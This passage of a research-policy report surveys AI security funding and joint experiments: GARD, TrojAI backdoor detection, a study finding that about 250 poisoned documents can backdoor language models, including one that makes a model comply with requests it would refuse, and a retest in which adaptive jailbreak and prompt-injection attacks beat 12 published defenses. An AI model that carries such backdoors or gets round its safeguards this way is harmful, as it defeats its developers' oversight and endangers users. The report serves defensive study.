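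Invited experts can identify problems that a questionnaire would miss, and their disagreements are informative because they know the subject. Their agreement is harder to interpret, because organizers choose whom to invite and researchers who attend a meeting on research priorities are unlikely to conclude that the field needs less research. NSF funds the Computing Community Consortium, for example, which recommended more investment in research. The advice may still be right, but several panels asking for the same thing is weaker evidence than it seems, particularly when none of them had to say which other spending should be cut.

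### Do academics study the attacks that companies face?

Some participants in these workshops doubted that academic research focused on the right attacks. Musser and colleagues cite counts that put adversarial machine learning at less than 1% of academic AI research, and add that much of this work concerns evasion under unrealistic conditions. Many papers assume, for instance, that an attacker can change individual pixels in the image a model receives, which someone trying to fool a security camera usually can't do.

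In September 2022, the ATLAS catalog contained 15 case studies. Musser and colleagues counted only one, the Tay episode, as both a real attack and of a type that academics studied. They thought the catalog greatly undercounted attacks because companies avoid publicity.

Apruzzese and colleagues made this criticism in a 2023 paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. An attacker can compute a gradient to find the most effective small changes to an input. They argued that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that researchers should take more account of what an attack costs. Their examples include the cropped and blurred phishing pages described earlier.

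In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) went further and argued that most companies should not try to build robust models, meaning models trained to resist manipulation. Such training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing and make a model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Their basic calculation compares the cost of errors. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the fraction of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Suppose that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the robust model errs no more often on attacks than on other inputs, and that all errors cost the same. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are then equally good when

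*z* = *pA*.

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the robust model must reach 94.99%, almost the same accuracy as the ordinary model.

The answer changes if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary mistake. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan. An honest borrower who gets one by mistake may repay it, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. If an attack costs *k* times as much as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss of accuracy becomes

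*z* = *kpA* / (1 − *p* + *kp*).

If 1% of inputs are attacks and *k* is 10, a robust model would be worthwhile at any accuracy above about 86.3%. Raff and colleagues accept that some companies need robust models. For the rest, they prefer changes to the surrounding system, such as using cryptographic signatures to show that nobody has altered the training data.

On this view, the companies that assigned no staff to the problem in 2020 may have been setting sensible priorities, whereas Siva Kumar and colleagues saw a gap that needed filling. Deciding between these readings requires an estimate of *p*, the fraction of inputs that are attacks, and the surveys do not provide one. Grosse and colleagues measured how many people had ever seen an attack, which is a poor guide to *p*. Companies could estimate *p* from their own logs, if they can recognize the attacks in them.

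There is also evidence that academic attacks can work outside the laboratory. At the 2018 workshop, Athalye showed a three-dimensional object that a model misclassified from every angle, according to the National Academies' *Detection and Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks and Anomalies* (2019). He also explained that an attacker who cannot see inside a model can estimate its gradient by sending it many inputs, and that Google's commercial image-recognition service was vulnerable. Rama Chellappa, who chaired the planning committee, replied that many of these problems might disappear if a human examiner worked alongside the model. That is plausible for forensic work, where an expert studies each image, but less so for a service that handles millions of requests.

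The same audience disagreed about which kind of research academia rewarded too much. One participant said that attack papers were easier to publish than defense papers. Another saw a strong bias toward defenses, many of them weak, and wanted better attacks to expose them. Both complaints could be true, since a journal can publish too many attacks that nobody would use and too many poorly tested defenses.

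Musser and colleagues note that soon after ChatGPT's release, users were working together on prompts that made it ignore its safety rules. These users computed no gradients, which supports Apruzzese and colleagues' account of how people attack machine learning systems. But the attacks were common and took little skill, so it is no longer safe to assume, as Raff and colleagues did for most businesses, that few people will try.

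## Budgets and grant terms: who pays for university research

Expert panels have repeatedly asked for more public money for AI security. Funders rarely count this money separately, so the current total is hard to establish. In its budget request for fiscal 2027, NSF lists AI and cybersecurity as separate agency-wide investments and has no line for the security of AI itself. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* puts the agency's spending on AI since 2018 at more than $2 billion but doesn't give a share for security. In *The 3 major security threats to AI*, Strout (2019) reports that Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought less than 1% of the money going into AI addressed its security weaknesses. That estimate predates ChatGPT, and total spending has since grown so much that the same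 percentage would now be a far larger sum.

### NSF's cybersecurity program

Individual programs are easier to trace than totals. The current call for proposals for NSF's main program is *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)* (NSF, 2024). NSF expects to spend $60 million a year on about 75 awards, 60 for research and 15 for education, or an average of about $800,000 each. A research award can last up to four years and cannot exceed $1.2 million. The call is still open, and the next target date is January 25, 2027.

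AI is one of the program's five topics. It covers attacks on AI systems, attackers' use of AI, the use of AI to detect attacks, and machine learning that protects privacy. An equal split among the five topics would give AI $12 million a year, and an equal split among its four subjects would give research on attacks against AI systems $3 million. NSF has announced no such split, so the real figure could be much higher or lower.

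Under the program's terms, NSF prefers research that uncovers general principles and holds up against attackers who adapt, rather than fixes for a single product. Arrow expected companies to neglect this kind of research. NSF also excludes proposals that focus mainly on offensive techniques, so researchers who want to study attacks on AI have to present them as part of work on defense. They usually can, but the rule is awkward for a field that has exposed many weak defenses by attacking them.

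NSF made an earlier, larger award on the subject in 2018, giving $10 million over five years to a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning. Penn State led the center, with Stanford, Virginia, Wisconsin–Madison and the Berkeley and San Diego campuses of the University of California. Its researchers were to defend trained models against manipulated inputs, find rigorous ways to measure robustness, and study the abuse of models that generate text or images. The award was about 13% of the $78.2 million in new cybersecurity projects that NSF (2018) announced at the same time. An even split would have given each university about $333,000 a year.

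Patrick McDaniel of Penn State, who led the center, hoped to develop learning algorithms with "rigorous and meaningful guarantees" before machine learning spread to critical systems. Such guarantees are still lacking, but the problem may be very hard and partial progress is useful, so NSF's money was not necessarily wasted. Readers cannot infer a project's results from the grant announcement, which describes what the funder hoped for, or from the amount awarded.

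### The 2025 terminations and the budget fights

On April 18, 2025, NSF (2025) issued a new statement of priorities and began canceling grants that did not fit it. The agency's director said it would no longer support anti-misinformation research that could be used to infringe Americans' freedom of speech, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (Nextgov/FCW, 2025). Eos reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, counted 402 canceled grants worth $233 million. Kelley and DiMolfetta put the number at around 430. Their list includes projects on detecting deepfakes, advancing AI and protecting cyber-physical systems (computer-controlled machinery, such as a power plant), as well as a cybersecurity scholarship program.

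The cancellations continued, and *DOGE Terminated 1,752 NSF Grants Worth $1.4 Billion* (Griffin, 2026) cites a tally for the year to April 2026. Education research lost 839 grants worth $888 million, and the social sciences lost 320 worth $91 million. All other NSF fields combined, including computer science, lost the remaining 593, worth roughly $420 million. None of these accounts identifies adversarial machine learning as a target, so the field's direct loss was probably small.

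Researchers on the edges of the field were at greater risk of losing grants. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant on teaching people about AI more than a year before it was due to end. She told Miller and Zimmer (2025) that this was the grant she had thought "totally safe", and she received no official explanation. NSF's cybersecurity program had earlier invited research on manipulated information, which NSF described at the time as a potential danger to national security. Researchers who accepted that invitation could later have lost their grants because of that work.

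The program has also narrowed. In July 2025 NSF stopped accepting its education proposals, which had been due to receive about 15 of the 75 awards each year. By April 2026 new awards in every NSF directorate were behind the pace of previous years, even 2025, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026). The same month, NSF suspended 18 grants at Berkeley, alleging that the researchers had not fully disclosed foreign funding. The researchers told reporters that they had received none, according to Grant Witness (2026), a group that tracks cancellations. The grants cover many subjects, and the suspensions seem to have had more to do with the university than with any one field.

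NSF's total budget barely changed during this period. The administration asked Congress to cut it by 57%, from $9.1 billion in fiscal 2025 to $3.9 billion in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). George Mason University told its faculty that Congress instead kept the budget at about the same level. The administration then proposed a 54% cut for 2027. Even if Congress rejects every cut, the proposals create uncertainty for a professor deciding whether to take on a doctoral student for five years.

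Military research has fared better than civilian research. Congress largely gave the Defense Department the research budget that the president requested for 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* describes this as a sign that money is shifting away from civilian agencies. The most prominent new AI security program, run jointly by DARPA and NSF, concentrates on military needs.

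### AI Forge: from workshop to contract

Before the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, had urged the government to name AI security as a research priority in it. The plan called for DARPA to lead a research program with CAISI and NSF. The resulting program, AI Forge, covers interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping a model within the limits its operators set) and adversarial robustness (keeping it working properly under attack).

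DARPA's *AI Forge* justifies the program on the grounds that private industry underfunds work on these problems because it has no immediate commercial payoff. Matthew Marge, the program's manager, was blunter in an August talk, where one slide read, "The market will not solve this organically" (Marge 2026, in *Frontier AI for National Security*). This is Arrow's argument applied to defense, and it fits some of the program's problems better than others. A company that sells chatbots has little reason to build an agent that can work with files at several levels of secrecy without leaking information between them. But AI Forge also covers sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, and every company that sells agents needs a reliable one. Public funding for sandboxes could partly replace money that companies would have spent anyway.

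The agencies chose the problems with the companies. In January 2026 they held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA drew on it for a list of 15 research challenges, five in each subject. The five on adversarial robustness were:

- training models safely on data that may be poisoned;
- defending against attackers, including other AI systems, that probe a model repeatedly and adapt;
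- keeping a group of agents working when an attacker has taken over some of them;
- protecting systems that keep learning from new data;
- measuring robustness well enough for officials to rely on the result.

On June 1, DARPA asked universities to describe what they could contribute, and gave them three weeks to reply. Each could send only one response, with a senior official's approval. DARPA received nearly 130 and took this as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand". The responses show wide interest, but replying took little effort and committed nobody to anything. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) also told universities that the agency would show their responses to advisers who might include representatives of frontier AI companies.

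Riverside Research, a nonprofit, handles applications and contracts, and a company called GovSignals runs the program's website. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* sets out the selection process:

1. Riverside Research sends the members a call for proposals.
2. A university submits one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge.
3. The program's Governing Council, which DARPA leads with NSF, invites some of the teams to present their ideas at a Pitch Day.
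4. The council picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
5. The winners work for 12 months and then demonstrate their results to the council.

AI Forge's limit of one abstract each spreads the opportunity among universities, but one with several strong groups has to turn most of them away before the council sees their ideas. NSF's cybersecurity program sets no such limit. National laboratories cannot take part in AI Forge, but companies can join a university's team if Riverside Research approves.

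In June, DARPA expected awards of between $750,000 and $3 million or more. The cap in the first cycle was $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead. This is still a lot of money for one year of university research:

| Award | Maximum | Length | Maximum per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF cybersecurity research grant | $1.2 million | Up to 4 years | $300,000 if it runs for 4 years |
| Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning | $10 million | 5 years | $2 million, among six universities |
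| AI Forge, first cycle | $1.5 million | 12 months | $1.5 million, plus computing |

Computing support does not count toward the cap. Applicants estimate how much computing time and how many model credits (prepaid use of a company's model) they need, with no fixed ceiling. This support could be worth as much to some teams as the cash, since few universities can afford to run thousands of long attacks on a leading commercial model. However, the first cycle offered models through the cloud and not on the universities' own machines, so credits cover the cost of using a model but do not necessarily give researchers access to its parameters.

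DARPA wants teams to release their work under a permissive open-source license, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and modify the work. It told universities not to respond if they could not accept shared ownership of results. Open licensing meets Arrow's requirement that knowledge be free to use once it exists. It does not settle when a team should publish an attack that still works, because a license governs only what people may do with a release.

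The rules on foreign researchers are stricter than those for most university work. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. Others can take part, and someone on an H-1B work visa could be the technical lead. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a justification and identity documents and get approval before the pitch stage. Many doctoral students in American computer science departments come from abroad, so a professor may have to assemble a different team for the project.

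There is no public sign of an award yet. According to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, the first cycle was closed in late August. At that time, the program's website listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. By late November, GovSignals had posted the agenda for a second cycle but had not named any winners from the first. The council may have chosen teams and still been negotiating their contracts, or it may not have announced its choices.

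The second agenda has nine challenges and adds a fourth subject, assurance, which is about whether continued trust in a system is justified. Adversarial robustness drops from five challenges out of 15 to two out of nine. Poisoning no longer has its own challenge, although one about operating through "compromise and disruption" may include it. DARPA plans to revise the list every six months to keep up with the technology. A doctorate takes about five years, so the list could change ten times before a student finishes. The program therefore suits experienced teams with an idea they can test within a year, but it is a poor way to fund the slow, uncertain work that universities are best placed to do. DARPA's earlier GARD program gave its teams several years, as did TrojAI, which was run by IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm.

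Other agencies pay for narrower projects. In August, for example, the Energy Department funded work on protecting the AI that detects faults in the electricity grid (University of Arkansas, *DOE Funds U of A Research to Safeguard the AI*, 2026).

### Britain and the European Union

The British government announced its Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024, with £8.22 million of public money and an invitation to companies to add more. Its partners include the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Like AI Forge, it aims to bring academics together with people who know about secret threats. But the laboratory studies how AI affects national security generally, including how hostile states might use it, so only part of the £8.22 million is for protecting AI systems.

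UK AISI tests models and makes grants to outside researchers. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in 2025 with £5 million, offered up to £200,000 per project for work on subjects that included safeguards against misuse. Its Alignment Project opened the same year with £15 million and offered up to £1 million per project, along with computing from Amazon. The Alignment Project mainly funds work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, which overlaps with security but is a different problem. Researchers outside Britain could apply, whereas AI Forge contracts only with American universities. An institute that tests models and makes grants can direct money toward weaknesses its testers keep finding. In the US, separate agencies handle testing and most grant-making, so they would have to share that information with each other.

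The European Union has funded a standing network, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, which began in September 2022 under Horizon Europe, the EU's main research program. It links universities and companies in several countries and is coordinated by CISPA, a German research center for cybersecurity. Researchers in a network can keep working together after a single project ends. But the network covers safety as well as security, so its spending on security is no easier to separate out than NSF's.

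### Companies and philanthropists

Company grants range from large pooled funds to support for a single student. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for outside research. Mace AI (2026) is paying for one doctoral student at the University of Virginia in a laboratory that studies how to understand and evaluate AI agents. The fellowship covers the 2026–27 academic year, and the company can renew it.

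Philanthropists sometimes fund research through a public agency. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, which both give away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, joined NSF in funding a program called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The program made awards in 2023 and 2024 for research on robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems that use machine learning. Such an arrangement lets donors use NSF's reviewers and gives NSF more money for a subject it already wants to support.

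In February 2025, researchers from that program met other specialists at a workshop that Rajeev Alur organized at the University of Pennsylvania. Their report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), covers attacks and defenses among other topics, and acknowledges that many methods for making models robust assume "narrow and artificial threat models". It also makes the familiar argument that safety needs public funding because it is hard to turn into revenue, though many of the participants held public grants themselves.

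### Does company money bias the research?

Researchers may go easy on a company that funds them. The best evidence of this comes from medicine. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical research, Lundh and colleagues compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Studies funded by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to have favorable results and 34% more likely to have favorable conclusions.

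How well the comparison with drug trials applies to AI security depends on what the researcher is studying. A drug trial tests the sponsor's own product, and the result may affect large sales. The situation is similar when a student evaluates the sponsor's own model. A company that funds work on poisoning in general has much less at stake in any one finding, and may even want to hear bad news early.

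Funders can also influence research by choosing its questions. In AI Forge, companies helped draw up the first list of challenges and have seats on a scientific advisory board. DARPA has told them that the program will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems, meaning the methods others will use to check their products. One of the 15 challenges concerns systems that keep learning after release, and its premise is that their benefits outweigh their risks. A team funded to make these systems secure would find it hard to conclude that nobody should deploy them. The premise may well have come from the armed forces rather than the companies, since it is based on the need to adapt quickly in battle. The program has published no results, so there is no evidence yet that any sponsor has influenced the findings.

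Free access to a model also makes researchers dependent on the company that provides it. The company can withdraw the credits, so a researcher who needs them for future work may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass it. But if academics refused all company help, they could study only the models that anyone can download, which are usually some months behind the best commercial ones. Researchers would be less dependent on any one company if several competing companies gave them money and credits, or if a public agency bought access for them.

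Greg Frank, Mace AI's chief scientist, argues that a university is a good place to develop methods because others can inspect and verify them. Open licensing in AI Forge serves the same purpose. Such checking is a good reply to the fear of rigged results, because a rival group can rerun a test and expose any rigging. It does not help with results that researchers decide not to publish, or with projects they never propose. A contract that guarantees the right to publish would help with the first problem. So would longer funding, since a student whose fellowship comes up for renewal every year has a reason to keep the sponsor happy.

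Public funders also favor some subjects over others. NSF canceled grants in 2025 because its political leadership had changed its view of which subjects deserved support. That is a more direct intervention than anything on record from the companies in AI Forge. Researchers are safest when they can turn to a second funder if the first one objects to their work. AI Forge offers less of this protection than one might expect from its 13 government sponsors, because a single council chooses all the projects.

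## Controlled experiments by mixed research teams

Four joint research projects have published enough results to be judged. Two are the US government programs GARD and TrojAI. The other two are papers from 2025 whose authors came from companies, universities and, in one case, a government institute. In all four, researchers tested attacks or defenses under known conditions and measured what happened.

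### GARD: common tools for testing defenses

DARPA (2019) said it was starting Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a four-year program, because most defenses against evasion worked only against the attacks their designers had in mind. The call for proposals asked for theory, for defenses against broad classes of attack, and for realistic tests. Every defense team had to protect models that read still images and models that handle audio or video. The tests were to include attackers who knew everything about a model, attackers who could only send it inputs, and attackers with neither that knowledge nor that access.

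No organization could both build defenses and evaluate them. DARPA wanted to avoid conflicts of interest and get objective results. On the defense side, Intel (2020) led a team with the Georgia Institute of Technology. The shared test tools came from IBM, Google Research, MITRE, the University of Chicago and the contractor Two Six Technologies. DARPA's *GARD* lists four of them, all open to outside researchers:

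- Armory, a platform for running the same tests on different defenses and repeating them;
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defenses;
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying whether physical patches fool systems that detect objects;
- a set of "test dummies" from Google, simple examples of common approaches to defense.

Armory takes many of its attacks from the toolbox and uses data that MITRE produced, according to DARPA (2021). IBM had started the toolbox before GARD, without DARPA's help. Bruce Draper, who managed the program, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that GARD "made it better" (*DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*). DARPA added common test scenarios and evaluators who had no defense of their own under test.

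Under the 2019 rules, defense teams were not responsible for inventing attacks and were to rely on published ones, including any that appeared during the program. This made the results easier to compare, but a new defense could do well because nobody had yet designed an attack against it, unless the evaluators adapted the known attacks to each defense.

The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024, the year the program was due to wind down. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said the program had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the military. DefenseScoop's report on his talk, *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, gives no figures for how well the defenses worked and names no military system that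 uses them.

GARD seems to have done more for testing than for defense. The 2019 call described training a model on manipulated examples as a promising approach, but a slow one that protected only against the kind of change used in training. NIST's 2025 taxonomy still lists this approach as one of the few that have held up. Testing also remains unsolved, since DARPA asked universities again in 2026 for common measures of robustness to replace "ad-hoc evaluations". However, the new request is mainly about language models and agents, while GARD was designed around images, sound and video.

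### TrojAI: hidden tests for backdoors

Someone who downloads a finished model usually cannot see its training data, and a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. IARPA started the TrojAI program to find out whether an inspector can detect a backdoor from the finished model alone. The program began work in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended it to include removing backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

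The detectors came from several mixed teams. ARM, a chip designer, worked with the University of California San Diego. Perspecta, a defense contractor, worked with Purdue, Rutgers and Indiana universities, and SRI International, a nonprofit institute, worked with Stony Brook and Boston universities. NIST ran the tests, with help from laboratories at Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon universities and from Sandia National Laboratories. The evaluators trained 19,264 models for the program and put backdoors in about half of them.

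Each round of testing worked as follows:

1. The evaluators released some of the models, with labels showing which had backdoors, so that teams could develop their detectors.
2. They kept a second group of models secret as the test.
3. Each team packaged its detector as a program and sent it to NIST, which ran it on the secret models with no internet connection and posted the score on a public website.
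4. In most rounds the evaluators also held back a third group of models. Teams could submit a new version about twice a day, and might have tuned their detectors to the test through repeated attempts. A detector tuned in this way would do worse on the third group.

NIST withheld the test models from the teams, although sending them would have been much easier for everyone. IARPA wanted detectors that work automatically, and researchers who had the models might have examined each one by hand.

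The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a backdoor if there were one. It takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method.

The main measure of success was the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. These are the best results for trigger inversion in some of the rounds:

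| Round | What the models did | Models released | Models in hidden test | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classified images | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Classified images | 1,007 | 288 | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Judged whether text was positive or negative | 1,656 | 504 | 0.95 |
| September 2021 | Answered questions about a text | 120 | 360 | 0.92 |
| September 2022 | Classified images | 288 | 216 | 0.86 |
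| August 2023 | Steered through a simulated maze | 222 | 296 | 1.00 |
| February 2024 | Spotted traffic from hijacked computers | 48 | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Generated text (large language models) | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |

The scores do not show steady improvement, and the rounds were not designed to measure it. The evaluators changed the task between rounds and released fewer labeled models over time, because a real inspector would have few examples to learn from. Maintaining a high score under those conditions is probably progress. The list makes the method look better than it is, because it includes only rounds in which trigger inversion gave acceptable results.

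The perfect score for language models needs careful interpretation because the hidden test had only 12 models. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that guessed would rank all 12 correctly about once in 924 attempts, so the result was probably not luck. But the backdoors in the test worked at least 95% of the time. When the evaluators later tried the four detectors with perfect scores on models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. This matters because an attacker who can try a trigger many times may be content with a backdoor that works only occasionally. In an earlier round, on question answering, a similar change had made little difference, and the median drop was less than 0.05.

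Detectors also tended to work best on the round they were built for. One from ARM and San Diego did well on its own round of image classifiers and poorly on the rounds before and after. The detectors from Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers generalized better with each round. Many false alarms came from clean models that had learned misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can sometimes exploit a shortcut just like a planted backdoor, so the alarm may be useful even when nobody has tampered with the model.

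For removal, the evaluators scored each attempt on how far it weakened the backdoor and how much of the model's ordinary ability it preserved. If *S* is the backdoor's success rate and *A* is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, the score is

(*S*before − *S*after) / *S*before × *A*after / *A*before.

A treatment that cut a backdoor's success from 100% to 40% and the model's accuracy from 80% to 76% would score 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. In a snapshot of the language-model results taken around the end of 2024, the best score was 0.52. An entry named after NIST's own example program scored 0.45, so the best team had not improved much on the starting point.

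Reese and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors is feasible but difficult, that nobody can yet remove one with certainty, and that large language models are "a security crisis". That last conclusion seems at odds with a perfect detection score, but the program's limited scope explains most of the discrepancy. Its largest models had nine billion parameters, and it did not cover agents or advanced reasoning models. Keltin Grimes, one of the program's evaluators, and colleagues have also shown that a general subject, rather than a fixed phrase, can trigger a backdoor, which gives a detector far more possibilities to search.

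One party probably could not have run this experiment alone. A university team that made its own test models would have known which ones had backdoors, and few companies would train thousands of faulty models for other people's benefit. The evaluators also got better results by combining detectors from different teams than by combining detectors from a single team.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

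TrojAI's evaluators chose how much poisoned data to use. Researchers studying how much a real attacker would need had usually expressed the amount as a percentage of the training data. One earlier study had poisoned 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who must poison a fixed percentage has more work to do as models grow. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens (word fragments). Poisoning 0.1% of that would take about 155,000 documents of average length for this kind of experiment.

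In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption behind that figure. The researchers came from UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and some also belonged to the University of Oxford or ETH Zurich. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also varied the amount of clean data. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. They used a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger phrase.

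One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. That model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect, so the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data.

The researchers found the same pattern when they resumed training an existing open model and gave it a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They also found it in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. There, the backdoor made the model comply with requests it would otherwise have refused. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

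According to the paper, Ed Chapman of the Turing Institute and Xander Davies of UK AISI and Oxford ran the experiments that led to the main hypothesis. Javier Rando of Anthropic and ETH Zurich designed and ran the largest training experiments, with advice from two Anthropic colleagues. Alexandra Souly of UK AISI ran most of the smaller ones, which relied partly on open models from the nonprofit EleutherAI and on publicly funded British computers. The central idea came at least partly from outside Anthropic, though Anthropic could perhaps have done all the work itself. The public bodies would have struggled to train 72 models on this scale. Anthropic also had little to gain commercially from the result, which suggests that developers like it are more exposed than they had thought.

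Souly and colleagues did not show that anyone could poison a commercial chatbot in this way. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the full safety training that developers apply later, and earlier research on this is inconclusive. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Planting a more complicated behavior, such as getting an agent to take harmful actions in particular situations, might require many more documents. The largest model they tested was small compared with leading commercial systems.

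In AI Forge's first agenda, in 2026, DARPA warned of "a trivially small, constant number of manipulated files", apparently drawing on this study. It judged that developers probably cannot guarantee the integrity of internet-scale data, so it asked for ways to limit the harm from bad data and for tests that reveal a backdoor when nobody can find the poisoned files. That response is reasonable if the finding holds for larger models and more dangerous behaviors, which the 2025 experiments leave open. Filtering still has some value, because if an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents to get through, a filter that catches 90% of them forces the attacker to plant about 2,500.

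### Twelve defenses, tested again

Researchers who propose a defense normally test it themselves. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Many had used a fixed list of known attacks, and others had used general-purpose attack programs without adjusting them to the defense. Nasr and colleagues used attackers that adapted to each defense and had plenty of computing power.

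| Kind of defense | Number tested | Attacks that succeeded in the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | More than 95% for each |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | 4 | 71% for one, more than 90% for the others |
| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 2 | 76% for one, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked; the other failed in every case |

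Two of the defenses that use extra instructions had let through as few as 1% of attacks from a fixed list. One of the trained models had let through 2%, but it let through 96% in the retest. Participants in a contest organized for the study also beat every defense they faced.

The research team included staff from three competitors, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as academics and the contest's organizers. Milad Nasr of OpenAI, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic and Chawin Sitawarin of Google DeepMind each developed a different kind of automated attacker. A defense that resists one kind may fail against another, so including people with different methods made the test harder to pass, although one group could have built all three attackers.

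Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker could beat each defense, not how much effort that took, so their figures do not mean that 96% of real attacks would succeed. They followed each original paper's test conditions where they could, so the 12 results are not a ranking of the defenses. They still see some use for filters, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

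The 12 defenses did not include CaMeL, which several of the authors had helped to design. CaMeL limits what an agent can do with untrusted material instead of trying to recognize attacks, so the retest provides little evidence about that approach. Some of the defenses tested did have ties to the authors. One of the filters was a Google product, and Sander Schulhoff, who helped to run the human contest, had earlier published a guide to one of the defenses that failed.

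Some researchers have since adopted tougher tests. *CausalArmor* (2026), a defense for agents, was tested against attackers who could read the conversation and tailor their instructions to it. About 89% of these attacks succeeded against an undefended agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A filter that Nasr and colleagues had also tested stopped many attacks in this setting, but it blocked so much legitimate material that the agent became much less useful. *WARD* (2026), a defense for agents that browse the web, was also trained against an adaptive attacker. The attacker keeps trying until it gets past the defense, and the developers then train the defense on the attempts that worked. Both teams used benchmarks designed by other researchers, but each tested its own defense.

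### The case for independent evaluators

Outside testers are useful because inventors want their inventions to work, but also because self-testing can mislead even when every inventor is honest. Suppose that 100 groups each devise a useless defense and try it against a standard list of old attacks that exposes 80% of useless defenses. Twenty defenses pass, and their inventors publish excellent results, so a reader of the journals sees 20 successes and no failures. Only a different test, designed after the defenses were finished, would reveal the problem.

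The 2025 retest and the older record of broken defenses against evasion both fit this pattern. TrojAI provides more controlled evidence. In the February 2021 round, several early detectors from a team at Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers did very well on the models the evaluators had released and badly on the hidden ones. The team then submitted a version that did worse on the released models but better on the hidden ones, so without the hidden test, the earlier versions would have looked better.

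A poorly designed independent test can misdirect a whole field, because more people follow it than would follow one laboratory's private test. TrojAI's evaluators at first used a scoring rule that heavily punished confident mistakes, and teams spent a good deal of time adjusting their detectors' confidence scores instead of making the detectors more accurate. The evaluators later changed the rule. Independent testing is also expensive. NIST had to train thousands of models, secure its machines against unknown software and help teams whose programs would not run.

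Inventors should still attack their own defenses. Nasr and colleagues point out that the inventor of a defense is often in the best position to find its weaknesses, and they urge researchers to publish their code so that others can try too. Publishing code costs very little compared with a program like TrojAI and lets anyone act as the independent evaluator, but it does not ensure that anyone will. Researchers have less to gain from checking an obscure defense that a hospital uses than from breaking a famous one, which can build their reputation.

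How independent a tester needs to be depends on who might want a particular result. Company researchers are independent enough to test an academic defense, since they gain nothing if it passes. They would be less convincing as judges of their employers' products. GARD's rule against building and evaluating in the same program addresses conflicts of interest within a program, but DARPA chose both the builders and the evaluators and had its own interest in announcing a success.

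### From the laboratory to products

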